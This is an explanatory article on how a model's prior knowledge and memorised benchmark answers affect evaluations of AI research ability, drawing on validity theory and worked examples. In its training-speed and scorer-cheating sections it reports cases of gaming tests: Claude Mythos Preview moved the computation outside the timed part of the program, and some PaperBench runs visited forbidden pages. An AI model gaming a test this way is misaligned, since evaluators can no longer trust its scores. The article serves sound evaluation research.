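# When prior knowledge counts as contamination in evaluations of AI research ability

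## What AI research evaluations ask of a model, and what it may already know

An evaluation of AI research ability scores an AI system on part of a machine learning researcher's job. The system is normally an agent, meaning a language model with software that lets it write files, run code and read the output over many steps. Machine learning suits this kind of test because its experiments are programs that often finish within a day. But the field publishes most of its findings, and language models learn from published text, so a model can already know part of the answer when the test starts. People who use the scores disagree about whether this prior knowledge makes them invalid.

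### Four common tasks

One common task is to improve a training program, the script that adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model predicts text well. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) takes its tasks from a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model as fast as possible. The record fell from 45 minutes at the start of the contest to 81.2 seconds by May 2026 (*modded nanoGPT WR*, 2026). The AI agent receives an earlier record-holder's script and has to train a model to the same quality in less time. Agents are scored on speed, so an idea from an old paper counts as much as an original one.

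In a replication task, the agent gets a published paper and has to rebuild its experiments. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference, each with a marking scheme written with one of the paper's authors. Together, the schemes contain 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements. The agent writes its code from scratch and may not look at the authors' code. A language model grades the attempts because a human expert needs tens of hours to grade a single one.

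In a rediscovery task, the agent has to find a known research result without being shown it. Most of the tasks in *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) come from studies of how language models behave. One is based on the paper *Lost in the Middle*. The agent receives data and the question of how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in a long input. It has to design the experiment, run it and write a conclusion. The published result is that accuracy is highest when the relevant document comes at the start or end of the input, and lowest when it comes in the middle. An automatic grader splits the agent's conclusion and the published one into individual claims and counts the matches.

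Other evaluations ask the agent to pursue an open question and write a paper about it. Here there is no answer key. As Wang and colleagues note, human review of such papers is expensive, so many projects rely on a language model as referee. Nor do the builders of research agents always check whether a result is new. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 working systems and found a reported method for checking novelty in only 38% of them. (That figure is rough, since their coders agreed less well about novelty than about which files a project had released.)

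Prior knowledge helps in a different way in each case. An agent replicating a paper is given the method, so having seen it before helps little, but having seen the paper's original code could help a lot. In a rediscovery task, the model may have already read the hidden finding. On an open question, a model can restate an old idea, and a careless referee may mistake it for a new one. When the task is to speed up a training program, somebody has often already written up the most effective changes.

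### Overlap between the test and the training data

A language model's knowledge comes mostly from its training data, a very large collection of text that includes web pages, research papers and computer code. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which that data contains little or nothing. A paper published after the cutoff is probably new to the model, but an earlier one may or may not be in the data, and outsiders usually cannot check.

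Wang and colleagues checked their rediscovery tasks for contamination by comparing scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on papers from before and after 30 September 2024, which they took as the model's cutoff, within each level of difficulty. On the hard tasks, one agent running GPT-5 scored 22.6 out of 100 on the earlier papers and 31.0 on the later ones, the opposite of what we would expect if it remembered the earlier papers. On the medium tasks, it scored 44.5 on the earlier papers and 23.1 on the later ones. Each of these groups had only five to seven papers, so either gap could easily be noise, and Wang and colleagues claim only that they see no strong sign of contamination.

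Contamination ordinarily means overlap between the test data and the training data. People who can search both look for shared strings. A common threshold is a run of ten tokens (words or pieces of words), which *Agent2World* (2025) adopts from the developers of Llama 2. Everyone else has to look for signs of overlap in what the model writes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public models a few solved examples and one question from a test, and let them keep writing past the answer. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, went on to write out other questions from the same test that it had not been shown. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, in this way, together with the reference solutions. Marking every reproduced problem wrong lowered the model's HumanEval score from 100 to 3.66. Its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55,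 which moved it from first of the four models to last. The reduced scores are lower bounds, since the model might well have solved some of those problems without having seen them.

### The plain case: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests software repair and is one of the clearest cases of contamination. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code as it stood before the repair, and must write a change that passes a set of tests it cannot see. The projects are public, and so are the original human repairs, which the benchmark's users call gold patches.

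OpenAI compiled SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026, after the audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The tests were part of the reason. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that was not in the bug report.

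The auditors also checked whether models remembered the answers. They had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about each problem for 15 turns, varying its approach. All three models could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the problem text for some problems. In one case Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's identifier.

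These two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the problem doesn't mention, a model can easily pass by remembering the name but almost never through good engineering alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentions that Django, the web framework in question, may have gained such a parameter around version 4.1. A developer working on the problem at the time could not have remembered this, because the change the model had to write was the one that introduced the parameter.

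The audit does not establish how many points of any model's score come from exposure, but it does show why those points are a problem. People read the score as evidence that a model can repair software, and remembering one repair does little to help it fix the next bug. A more exact definition of contamination than overlap is therefore prior exposure that raises a test score without a matching rise in what the score is said to show. (The degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure is its construct validity.) The two definitions pick out the same cases for memorised bug fixes, but they can pick out different cases in research.

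### A trick that any competent researcher would try

Between the layers of a neural network, each number passes through a small formula called an activation function. A common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x)$$

Squared ReLU squares the result:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x)^2$$

For example, 3 becomes 9, and −2 still becomes 0. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) found this variant through an automated search over about 25,000 modified versions of the Transformer, the design behind most language models. The paper calls it the most effective change the search found. With 500 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the paper's full design matched the quality of a standard Transformer while using roughly a quarter of the computing.

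Suppose an agent receives a training script that uses ordinary ReLU and takes 20 minutes. The agent changes one line to use squared ReLU, and the script then takes 18 minutes. (These numbers are invented.) The agent has cut the time by 10% with a method that has been public since 2021. A competent human researcher would probably have tried the same thing in the first hour. Human contestants used it in the GPT-2 contest. Zhao and colleagues list squared ReLU among four changes that together cut the record from 22.3 minutes to 15.2, but the list doesn't show how much of the reduction came from squared ReLU.

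When a model speeds up a script with a trick that was in its training data, this looks like contamination by the ordinary definition. But the script does run faster, and the same trick may well speed up an unpublished script.

A trick that worked in one model design may fail in another, so a researcher who remembers it still has to find out whether it works in the case at hand. In ordinary Transformers, So and colleagues found that squared ReLU worked better than SwiGLU, a rival activation function. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares the two in a different design, nGPT, where SwiGLU did better by a margin that grew with scale to 1% of the training loss (the measure of prediction error that training is meant to reduce).

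### What a model can recall

Recall means using a method or answer that the model learned in training rather than working it out during the test. In the squared ReLU example it could take three forms:

- **A general method.** The model has learned that squared ReLU often makes Transformers cheaper to train. It still has to think of trying it here, write the code correctly and check that the script gets faster.
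- **The fact that the method works in this very setting.** The model has learned that squared ReLU helped in this contest, on more or less this script. It can skip the comparison with SwiGLU and spend no runs on ideas that failed for other people.
- **The exact solution to this task.** The model has learned the winning script and can write it out again. Hardly any research remains to be done.

All of these can produce the same changed line and the same measured time, so we cannot tell them apart by the score alone. The agent's log helps a little. An agent that tries five activation functions and keeps the best one has clearly run an experiment, but one that goes straight to squared ReLU might be remembering this contest or might just have good judgement about what to try first.

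When a model remembers an exact solution, its output sometimes includes details it had no other way to get. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a task that asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and specifies no vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. It might have guessed these, since textbooks print typical ranges for choir voices, but the results across tasks are harder to explain by guessing. An automatic judge found that Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks while solving them normally, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. An earlier study that the paper replicates also found that the newer model applied a hidden rule after the experimenters had edited the task to contradict it. Memory of a general method leaves no comparable trace, because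 a line of code that uses squared ReLU looks the same regardless of who wrote it or why.

### Looking the answer up, and cheating the scorer

An agent with web access can also find the answer during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes search results that only point to a benchmark's own pages, documents that contain the question or its source, and documents that also give the answer. It estimates that this contamination inflates scores on medical and scientific questions by up to 4%. In research tasks, the equivalent is finding the original code. Starace and colleagues used logs to catch 10 of 646 PaperBench runs using forbidden web pages, and gave each a score of zero. Testers can also prevent such visits by cutting off web access beforehand, but neither method works when a model recalls the answer from training.

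Cheating the scorer, which hardly anyone defends, means raising the score without doing the work, for instance by typing a paper's published results into the output file. Starace and colleagues rerun every submission on a clean machine, so that only results the code produces can count as replicated. Zhao and colleagues forbid changes to the validation data and to the lines that print the measurements. Using a recalled improvement differs from faking the timing because it does make the training script faster.

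### The dispute

People disagree about honest recall of general methods. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let coding agents work on the GPT-2 contest autonomously. It found that they were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving.

When the agent in such a run swaps in squared ReLU and the training time drops, two people reading the log might disagree about what it shows. One might call it skill, because researchers spend years learning which tricks exist and when to use them, and the agent chose a good one. The other might call it contamination, because the trick was in the agent's training data and the agent discovered nothing new to the field.

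## Why contamination depends on the claim

Both readers of that log could be right if they want the score for different purposes. Someone forecasting how much faster ordinary research would go with the model's help (the speedup claim) should count squared ReLU, because the model will bring the same trick to ordinary research. Someone asking whether the model can find results that nobody has published (the discovery claim) should leave it out. The general argument behind this answer is older than language models, and it has three premises:

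1. A score is valid or invalid as evidence for a particular conclusion. A test has no validity apart from the conclusions people draw from it.
2. Contamination makes a score worse evidence because something irrelevant to the conclusion has raised it.
3. Knowledge that is irrelevant to one conclusion can be relevant to another.

If these are all true, the same knowledge in the same run can contaminate a score for one purpose but not for another.

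### Validity belongs to an inference

The idea that tests are not valid in themselves comes from psychology. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". One of their targets was the Rorschach inkblot test, from which psychologists drew many kinds of conclusions about a patient. Cronbach and Meehl wanted separate evidence for each kind.

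They also give an invented example in which scores on some test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. To predict sweaty palms, we need only that correlation and a description of the experiment. But to conclude that test X measures proneness to anxiety, we need much more evidence, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. We would want to know, for instance, whether students with high scores also seem tense to their friends.

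Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, made this central to his theory of testing. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) repeats his 1989 definition of validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on test scores.

Michael Kane, also at the Educational Testing Service, turned the idea into a procedure called argument-based validation. The tester writes down every step from what the test-taker did to the final conclusion, along with the assumptions behind each step, and then checks whether the steps are coherent and the assumptions plausible. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) says that ambitious claims need more support than modest ones but tend to be more useful. In an account of the same approach, Kane does not call an interpretation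 valid unless it is well defined.

The agent that cut a training script from 20 minutes to 18 saved 10% on that script. One might argue that it would save about as much on similar scripts, that a company's own scripts are similar, including in how far published tricks can still improve them, and that the agent would therefore save the company about 10%. Prior knowledge can undermine only the step that treats the company's scripts as similar. If the company's engineers applied every published trick years ago, the saving won't carry over.

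Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply this tradition to AI in *Measurement to Meaning*. They first ask whether a claim is about a criterion, which testers can measure directly, or a construct, an abstract quality that they can only infer from its effects. Suppose a model does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The claim that it can also answer textbook linear algebra questions is about a criterion, and we can check it by giving the model those questions. The claim that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert is about a construct, so it needs evidence that the score tracks reasoning and not other factors. Salaudeen and colleagues list memorisation as one of those factors.

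Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a good score on GPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test, can support the claim that a model answers such questions well in biology, physics and chemistry, as long as the questions cover those fields properly and the result holds up on other question sets. The same score is much weaker evidence that the model has general reasoning abilities that extend beyond human specialisms. Earlier writers on AI measurement mostly asked how to build a better test for a given concept, while Salaudeen and colleagues also ask which claims an imperfect test can still support.

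### Help that has nothing to do with the claim

Messick describes two main ways a score can mislead. The test can be too narrow and miss part of the quality it is said to measure, or scores can vary for reasons unrelated to that quality, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. This variance can make a test too hard, as when the language of a history test is so difficult that poor readers fail it. It can also make a test too easy. Messick's examples are a reading-comprehension passage that some pupils already know well and a sight-reading exercise that uses a piece some musicians have already practised.

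Contamination makes an AI test too easy. A model that has already seen the fix for a Django bug is like a musician who has already practised the piece in a sight-reading test.

But Messick also says that what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". In his example of the test with difficult language, the reading demands are a flaw if testers want to measure subject knowledge. If they only want to predict performance in a later activity that requires reading, those demands are relevant and the scores can be valid. He also says that skill at explaining mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but is part of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Knowing the published literature seems to work the same way, since it is irrelevant to originality but surely part of being a good researcher.

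### A working definition

Two terms help here. The intended claim is the conclusion about the world that people want a score to support. The target work is the set of real tasks, outside the test, that the claim is about. This reference's own working definition, which goes further than Messick or Kane, is:

> Knowledge contaminates a score for a claim when it helps more on the test than it will on the target work.

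Prior knowledge helps a model if the model does better with it than it would without it. A memorised solution to one test task helps a great deal on the test but almost never outside it, so it contaminates nearly every claim that anyone would want to make. A general method may help about as much outside the test as on it, in which case it doesn't contaminate the claim.

Suppose published methods can solve only six of the ten tasks in a research test. A model solves those six and two of the other four, so it scores 80%. How well should we expect it to do on real work?

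The answer depends on how much of the real work published methods can answer. Call that share *p*. If the model does as well on each kind of task outside the test as it did inside, then:

$$\text{expected success} = p \times 100\% + (1 - p) \times 50\%$$

| Share of target work that published methods answer | Expected success | Amount by which the score of 80% is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | −15 points |
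| 60% | 80% | 0 points |
| 10% | 55% | 25 points |
| 0% | 50% | 30 points |

In the 60% row, the target work has the same mix as the test, so the score needs no correction, even though the model may have recalled six of its eight correct answers. In the bottom row, the discovery claim, the score is 30 points too high. In the top row, the score is too low because the model could use what it has read more often in the target work than on the test.

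To apply the definition, suppose the model would have solved only half of each kind of task if it had never read about the published methods. Reading about them then added 30 points to its test score. On the target work, where published methods answer 10% of tasks, it adds only 5 points. The difference is the 25 points in the table.

The 50% in the bottom row comes from four tasks, so one more or one fewer success would change it by 25 percentage points. A standard 95% confidence interval for two successes in four attempts runs from about 7% to 93%, so we can learn hardly anything about discovery from this test. The four tasks matter less when published methods are enough for 60% of the work, because they then get only 40% of the weight.

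### The same questions with the book open and closed

Exams are a good check on this argument because most people have firm views about them. Suppose a nursing school gives two groups of students the same twenty questions about drug doses but lets only one group use a reference manual. An open-book score supports the claim that a student can look up and apply the right dose, as on an ordinary ward, while a closed-book score supports the claim that the student knows the doses by heart, which matters in an emergency.

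If a student in the closed-book room hides a manual under the desk, her score is a misleading guide to how she would perform in an emergency. A student in the other room can use the same manual without making her score misleading. Both rooms get the same questions, so the questions can't be what makes the manual a contaminant. A leaked answer key would make scores misleading in both rooms, because neither a ward nor an emergency comes with one. In these cases the definition agrees with common sense.

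The definition gives an odder result if the student with the hidden manual goes on to work on a ward where manuals are always available. The manual helped her about as much in the exam as it will on the ward, so her score is not contaminated as a forecast of her work there. People would still say she cheated. This seems acceptable, because cheating means breaking a rule that the other students kept. The school probably also wants to rank its students, and her manual does contaminate the score for that purpose, since nobody else had one. Uneven exposure can distort a ranking of models in the same way, as it did with Baidu's ERNIE model.

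The comparison with exams is imperfect in one respect, because a nurse may or may not have a manual at work, but a model always has what it learned in training. What the model recalls is therefore closer to the student's memory than to the manual, which is more like web access.

### Changing the claim afterwards

One worry is that this argument can excuse any score. When a model is found to have recalled the answers, its developer can say the score was only meant to show something more modest. Salaudeen and colleagues partly allow this, since they let people start from an existing measurement and look for narrower claims it supports.

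Cronbach and Meehl argued that if a prediction fails and researchers reinterpret the test, they must collect fresh data to support the new interpretation before publishing it. The same applies to a new way of scoring an old test. So a developer who first claims that a model can make discoveries, then claims only that it speeds up research, has a new hypothesis that the old run can't confirm.

The more modest claim also relies on assumptions. In the ten-task example, a developer might weaken its claim from "this model solves 80% of unsolved problems" to "this model will succeed at 80% of our work". That is right only if published methods solve about 60% of the company's work, which someone has to check. Sometimes no weaker claim is useful. If a model recited a bug fix from SWE-bench Verified, its developer can safely claim only that the model can recite that fix.

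This doesn't address a developer who puts the score in a headline and the modest claim in an appendix. Readers will probably draw the ambitious conclusion anyway.

### Brittle skills

Some people hold that recall is always a fault because memorised skills break as soon as the task changes. There is evidence for this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports that models score significantly lower on a newer set of problems similar to those in GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren. Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason. They also warn about reusing questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Because AIME bans calculators, its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score wouldn't predict how well a model performs with larger numbers.

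The working definition already covers this, because a brittle skill is one that helps more on the test than elsewhere. The expected-success formula assumed that the model would solve every real task that a published method answers, just as it did on the test. Suppose it would solve only two-thirds of them, because some of the real tasks differ from the versions it has read about. Expected success for the company with the 60% mix is then:

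$$0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 60\%$$

Now 20 of the 80 points are contamination, even though the test has the right mix of tasks. So the objection is a good reason to measure how far recalled skills carry over, for instance by altering the tasks and rerunning the test.

Recall makes a score misleading for some claims but not for others. If Messick's musician has already practised the piece, her performance is a misleading measure of sight-reading but excellent evidence of how she will play that piece at a concert next week. Recalled research methods probably fall between these two cases. Squared ReLU, for instance, carries over to many model designs but not all.

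### One test with many users

A benchmark's developers publish a single score, and other people use it for purposes the developers never considered. A company may want a forecast, while a government may want to know whether a model is dangerous. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk. If contamination depends on the claim, it seems nobody can certify a benchmark as clean.

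That is true, and Cronbach and Meehl accepted the same point about psychological tests. Some inferences from a test can be valid and others invalid, and they thought the test's manual should report on the validity of each type it recommends. They also admitted that no developer can check every possible use.

Benchmark authors could still reduce the problem by publishing separate scores for tasks that a published method answers and tasks that none does. With "6 out of 6 and 2 out of 4" instead of "80%", each user can put in their own value of *p*. But somebody has to search the literature for every task, and may miss a relevant paper. Splitting a small test also makes the groups even smaller, and four tasks were already too few.

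### The case for a stricter rule

On a stricter view, contamination is a defect whatever the claim, and testers should remove it. A good argument for this view comes from sampling. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) lists three statistical conditions for reading a benchmark score as performance on a task: the test items should be representative, there should be enough of them, and they should be independent of the test-taker. Language models can fail the independence condition because their training data may include the items. A test uses a few tasks to estimate how a model would do on many others, and if the model has seen only those few, its score on them is a poor guide to the rest. This problem affects any claim that reaches beyond the test itself, as almost any claim worth making does.

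Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that the psychologist Denny Borsboom rejects the idea that validity depends on interpretation. On his account, as Freiesleben describes it, a test measures a quality only if the quality exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. If a model scored well because it had seen the answers, rewording the claim afterwards doesn't change what caused the score. Messick also writes that construct-irrelevant variance is "always a source of invalidity" when testers interpret a score as a measure of some quality.

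A flat rule against exposure is also much easier to enforce than the working definition. To apply the definition, we need to know how much a model's knowledge helped on the test and how much it will help on the target work. Outsiders usually know neither, and the people best placed to estimate both are often the model's developers, who have an interest in the answer.

The sampling argument seems right about exact solutions. A model that has memorised the winning script for a test task will rarely meet that task again, so its success says little about anything else. The argument is much weaker for general methods. No competent researcher is independent of the published literature either, and a test that required such independence would be testing somebody who had never studied the field. Borsboom's account doesn't settle the matter, because it needs a named quality before we can ask what caused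 the score. If the quality is command of machine learning, then having learned about squared ReLU is part of having it. (Freiesleben doubts that the account suits language models at all, since it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess a quality like reasoning.)

A strict rule can also produce wrong forecasts. Suppose testers remove all six tasks that published methods answer, and the model's score falls to 50%. A company where published methods answer 60% of the tasks would then expect the model to succeed half the time, when it will succeed 80% of the time. The rule makes more sense for people who would much rather underestimate a model than overestimate it.

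Freiesleben also criticizes Messick and Kane for saying a lot about justifying inferences and not enough about what a test measures. That omission matters most when the target work is hard to sample. A company can list its recent projects and check them against the literature, but nobody can sample discoveries that haven't happened yet. For such cases Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's method, in which researchers first write down how the ability should relate to other abilities and then check whether the scores follow that pattern. For example, if reasoning should correlate with working memory, a model with excellent reasoning scores and very poor memory scores would make us doubt either the tests or the theory.

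### How often benchmark papers define and defend what they measure

All of this requires benchmark authors to write down what their scores should show. Bean and colleagues checked how often they do something close to this. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for benchmarks and language models left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

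One main reviewer coded each paper with a standard list of questions. A second reviewer repeated the work for a random 46 papers, and the two agreed only moderately (0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The review leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review, and most of the papers it covers are not about AI research ability.

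Of the 445 papers, 78.2% define what they measure. Bean and colleagues judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. That leaves about 41% of all the papers with a widely agreed definition. Only 53.4% of the papers offer any evidence or argument that the benchmark measures what it is said to measure.

A paper can define "reasoning" carefully and still not say which real tasks its score is about. The review's closest question to this was whether a paper compared its benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 31.2% did. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. For most of the others, using the score to draw conclusions about real work depends on a comparison that the paper did not make.

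## When the claim is faster AI research

A company forecasting how much time a new model would save its researchers has good reason to count what the model recalls, because human researchers routinely reuse known methods. They copy a data loader from an old project, try a setting that worked for somebody else, and read the documentation when a library crashes. Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* argues that ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart, and that most of the progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. A model could help a great deal with that work without having any original ideas.

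The model will also have its prior knowledge when the company uses it, so a score that excludes that knowledge would describe a model no researcher will work with.

### How much time known methods take up

What recall is worth depends on how researchers spend their time. Divide their working hours without AI into work that known methods can do and everything else. Let *w* be the share of time that goes to known-method work, *a* the number of times faster that work gets with the model, and *b* the same figure for the other work. Then:

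$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{\frac{w}{a} + \frac{1-w}{b}}$$

The denominator adds up the time each kind of work still takes. Suppose the model makes known-method work 10 times faster and other work 1.2 times faster (both numbers are invented). If known-method work takes up 60 of every 100 hours, those 60 hours shrink to 6 and the other 40 to about 33. The total is about 39 hours, so the research goes about 2.5 times faster. If known-method work takes up only 30 of the 100 hours, the total is about 61 hours and the speedup is about 1.6.

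Suppose testers somehow removed everything the model had read about known methods, and the model then sped up that part of the work only twofold. For the company where such work takes 60% of the time, the testers would forecast an overall speedup of about 1.6, but the company will actually get 2.5.

A higher score on known-method work soon makes little difference, though. If the 10 were 52, the company's speedup would rise only from 2.5 to 2.9. Even if known-method work took no time, the other work would still take 33 hours, so the speedup could never exceed about 3. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. It has already happened at Anthropic, where engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

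Whether a very high score includes recall may matter less for forecasting than the dispute suggests. If half of a 52-fold speedup came from recalled tricks, removing them would lower the forecast only from 2.9 to 2.8. An error in *w* matters far more, since a company that assumes 60% when the truth is 30% will expect 2.9 and get 1.7.

*w* is hard to measure. It is a share of time, so a company can't find it by counting tasks and needs records of how long each kind of work took before its researchers had AI. People also disagree about which work is routine and which is original. Anthropic's essay considers a case in which choosing directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work and Claude handles everything else. If "everything else" went 10 times faster, the formula would give an overall speedup of at least 6. Anthropic's researchers estimate about 4, and the company suspects that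 even this is too high. Much of the work other than choosing directions therefore probably speeds up by much less than 10 times.

### Known methods that save nothing

A lab that has already applied a trick gains nothing when a model suggests it again. Suppose four well-known changes each cut the running time of a training script by 20%. A test script has none of them, so a model that recalls all four cuts a 100-minute run to 41 minutes, a speedup of 2.4. The lab's own script already has three of the four, so the model can only cut a 100-minute run to 80 minutes, a speedup of 1.25. The model didn't cheat in either case, but its knowledge helped more on the test than on the target work. By the working definition, part of the test score is therefore contamination, even for the speedup claim.

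This is a reason to distrust tests with weak starting programs, but known methods can still be useful at a good laboratory. In one case from Anthropic's essay, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one environment setting after another until it found the debugging flag that caused the crashes. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days. Trying settings one at a time is a very old engineering method, and it worked on private code that no outsider had written about.

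A leading company's most valuable methods may also be unpublished. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanies the model, attributes the model's unusually large gains, where the company can identify their source, to human research. The details are too sensitive to publish. Training a model only on public text would not teach it about that research, although the company could show it the relevant documents.

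A model can still be useful for such work. Outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning task, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Based on human trials with a simpler version, the testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to reach the same insights. Anthropic warns that the task may have suited AI unusually well, because it was well defined and gave fast, clear feedback. *b* is probably lower on vaguer work.

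### Anthropic's training-speed task

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same small research task, which shows how hard it can be to turn a score into a claim about faster AI research. The model receives code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor (a CPU) rather than the specialised chips companies use for large models. It must make the code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks, so it repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. The score is how many times faster the code becomes.

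An expert's reference solution is 4 times faster than the starting code, and Anthropic estimates that a skilled human would need four to eight hours to get that far. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports an average of just under 3x, although that model's best attempts beat the expert. Less than a year later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports 34x. The Mythos Preview card adds figures for two more models:

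| Model | Average speedup | Time left from a 100-minute run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 3.0x | 33 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16.5x | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 34x | 2.9 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 51.9x | 1.9 minutes |

The last column is this reference's own calculation, and it is approximate because averaging speedups isn't quite the same as averaging times. It shows how the multiples can mislead. The score rose by about 14 between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, a saving of 27 minutes, while the rise of 18 between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview saved only one minute.

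We also can't convert 52x into hours of human work, because the time a person needs may not rise in proportion to the speedup. On another of Anthropic's tasks, which involves optimising low-level code, the company estimates that 4x takes a person one hour, 200x takes eight hours and 300x takes 40 hours. For the training task, Anthropic estimates that 4x takes four to eight hours but gives no estimate for higher speedups, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 52x would take an expert a week or is more than any expert could manage.

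#### The starting code

Anthropic discloses that the starting code trains a small model on a CPU and that an expert made it 4 times faster. It doesn't publish the code or say how well optimised it was. The code was probably poorly optimised, because nobody can make a well-optimised program 52 times faster, as the scores report. Specialists have worked on the company's real training code for years, so there should be much less room to speed it up.

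By mid-2026, Anthropic more or less agreed. *When AI builds itself* warns in a footnote that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that the number "should not be read as a real-world training speedup". In the system cards for Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic had justified the same task with a stronger claim, that it "directly measures potential for accelerating language model training pipelines".

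The comparisons recommended in the footnote, of models with each other and with the human reference, are a sensible use of the score because every model starts from the same code. A model that gets 52x where its predecessor got 3x has surely become better at something, though the improvement might not carry over to real training code.

#### Recalled optimisations

Anthropic doesn't report which changes the models made, or which of those changes the models had read about. It checked these runs for faulty tools, refusals and cheating, but it mentions no check for recall. It did catch Mythos Preview cheating. The model moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the timed part only had to look up the result. Anthropic excluded every run that failed validation, and people reviewed the highest-scoring runs.

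For the speedup claim, it is reasonable not to check for recall of general methods. If Mythos Preview knows more ways to speed up code than Opus 4 did, researchers who use it will benefit. But we don't know how much of the speedup would carry over to Anthropic's own training code. A list of the changes, marking those that code already uses, would be far more useful for estimating real savings than the average speedup is.

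Newly published tricks probably don't explain much of the rise from 3x for Opus 4 to 34x for Opus 4.6. According to the system cards, the public web data runs to March 2025 for Opus 4 and May 2025 for Opus 4.6, a difference of only two months. The later model may remember more of the same literature, or have had more practice at similar tasks during training. But with so little new material, most of the gain must come from how the model uses its training.

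### From 52x to less than 2x

Mythos Preview made the test program 52 times faster, but its estimated effect on real work is much smaller. Anthropic staff estimated that it made them about 4 times as productive, and the company estimates that it makes overall AI progress less than twice as fast.

#### What the staff reported

The estimate of about 4x comes from a survey of Anthropic's technical staff. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company polled 130people across its research teams in March 2026. They estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4x. The system card describes a wide spread of answers with a geometric mean of about 4x (an average suited to multiples, so that 2x and 8x average to 4x).

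We should expect most of the drop from 52 to 4, since little of a researcher's job is speeding up small, timed programs. If part of the job went 52 times faster and the rest didn't speed up at all, the fast part would have to account for about 76% of the original time to make the whole job 4 times faster. A separate survey of 18 staff found several things that still slow Mythos Preview down compared with an entry-level researcher, including vague tasks that last a week, understanding the organisation's priorities, and checking its own work.

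Even 4x may be too high. Anthropic itself expects that the true figure in March was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question. In a survey about Opus 4.6 a month or two earlier, 16 respondents reported gains of 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice as much output. That survey deliberately included people who weren't heavy users of AI, so the better model doesn't explain all of the difference between the two surveys.

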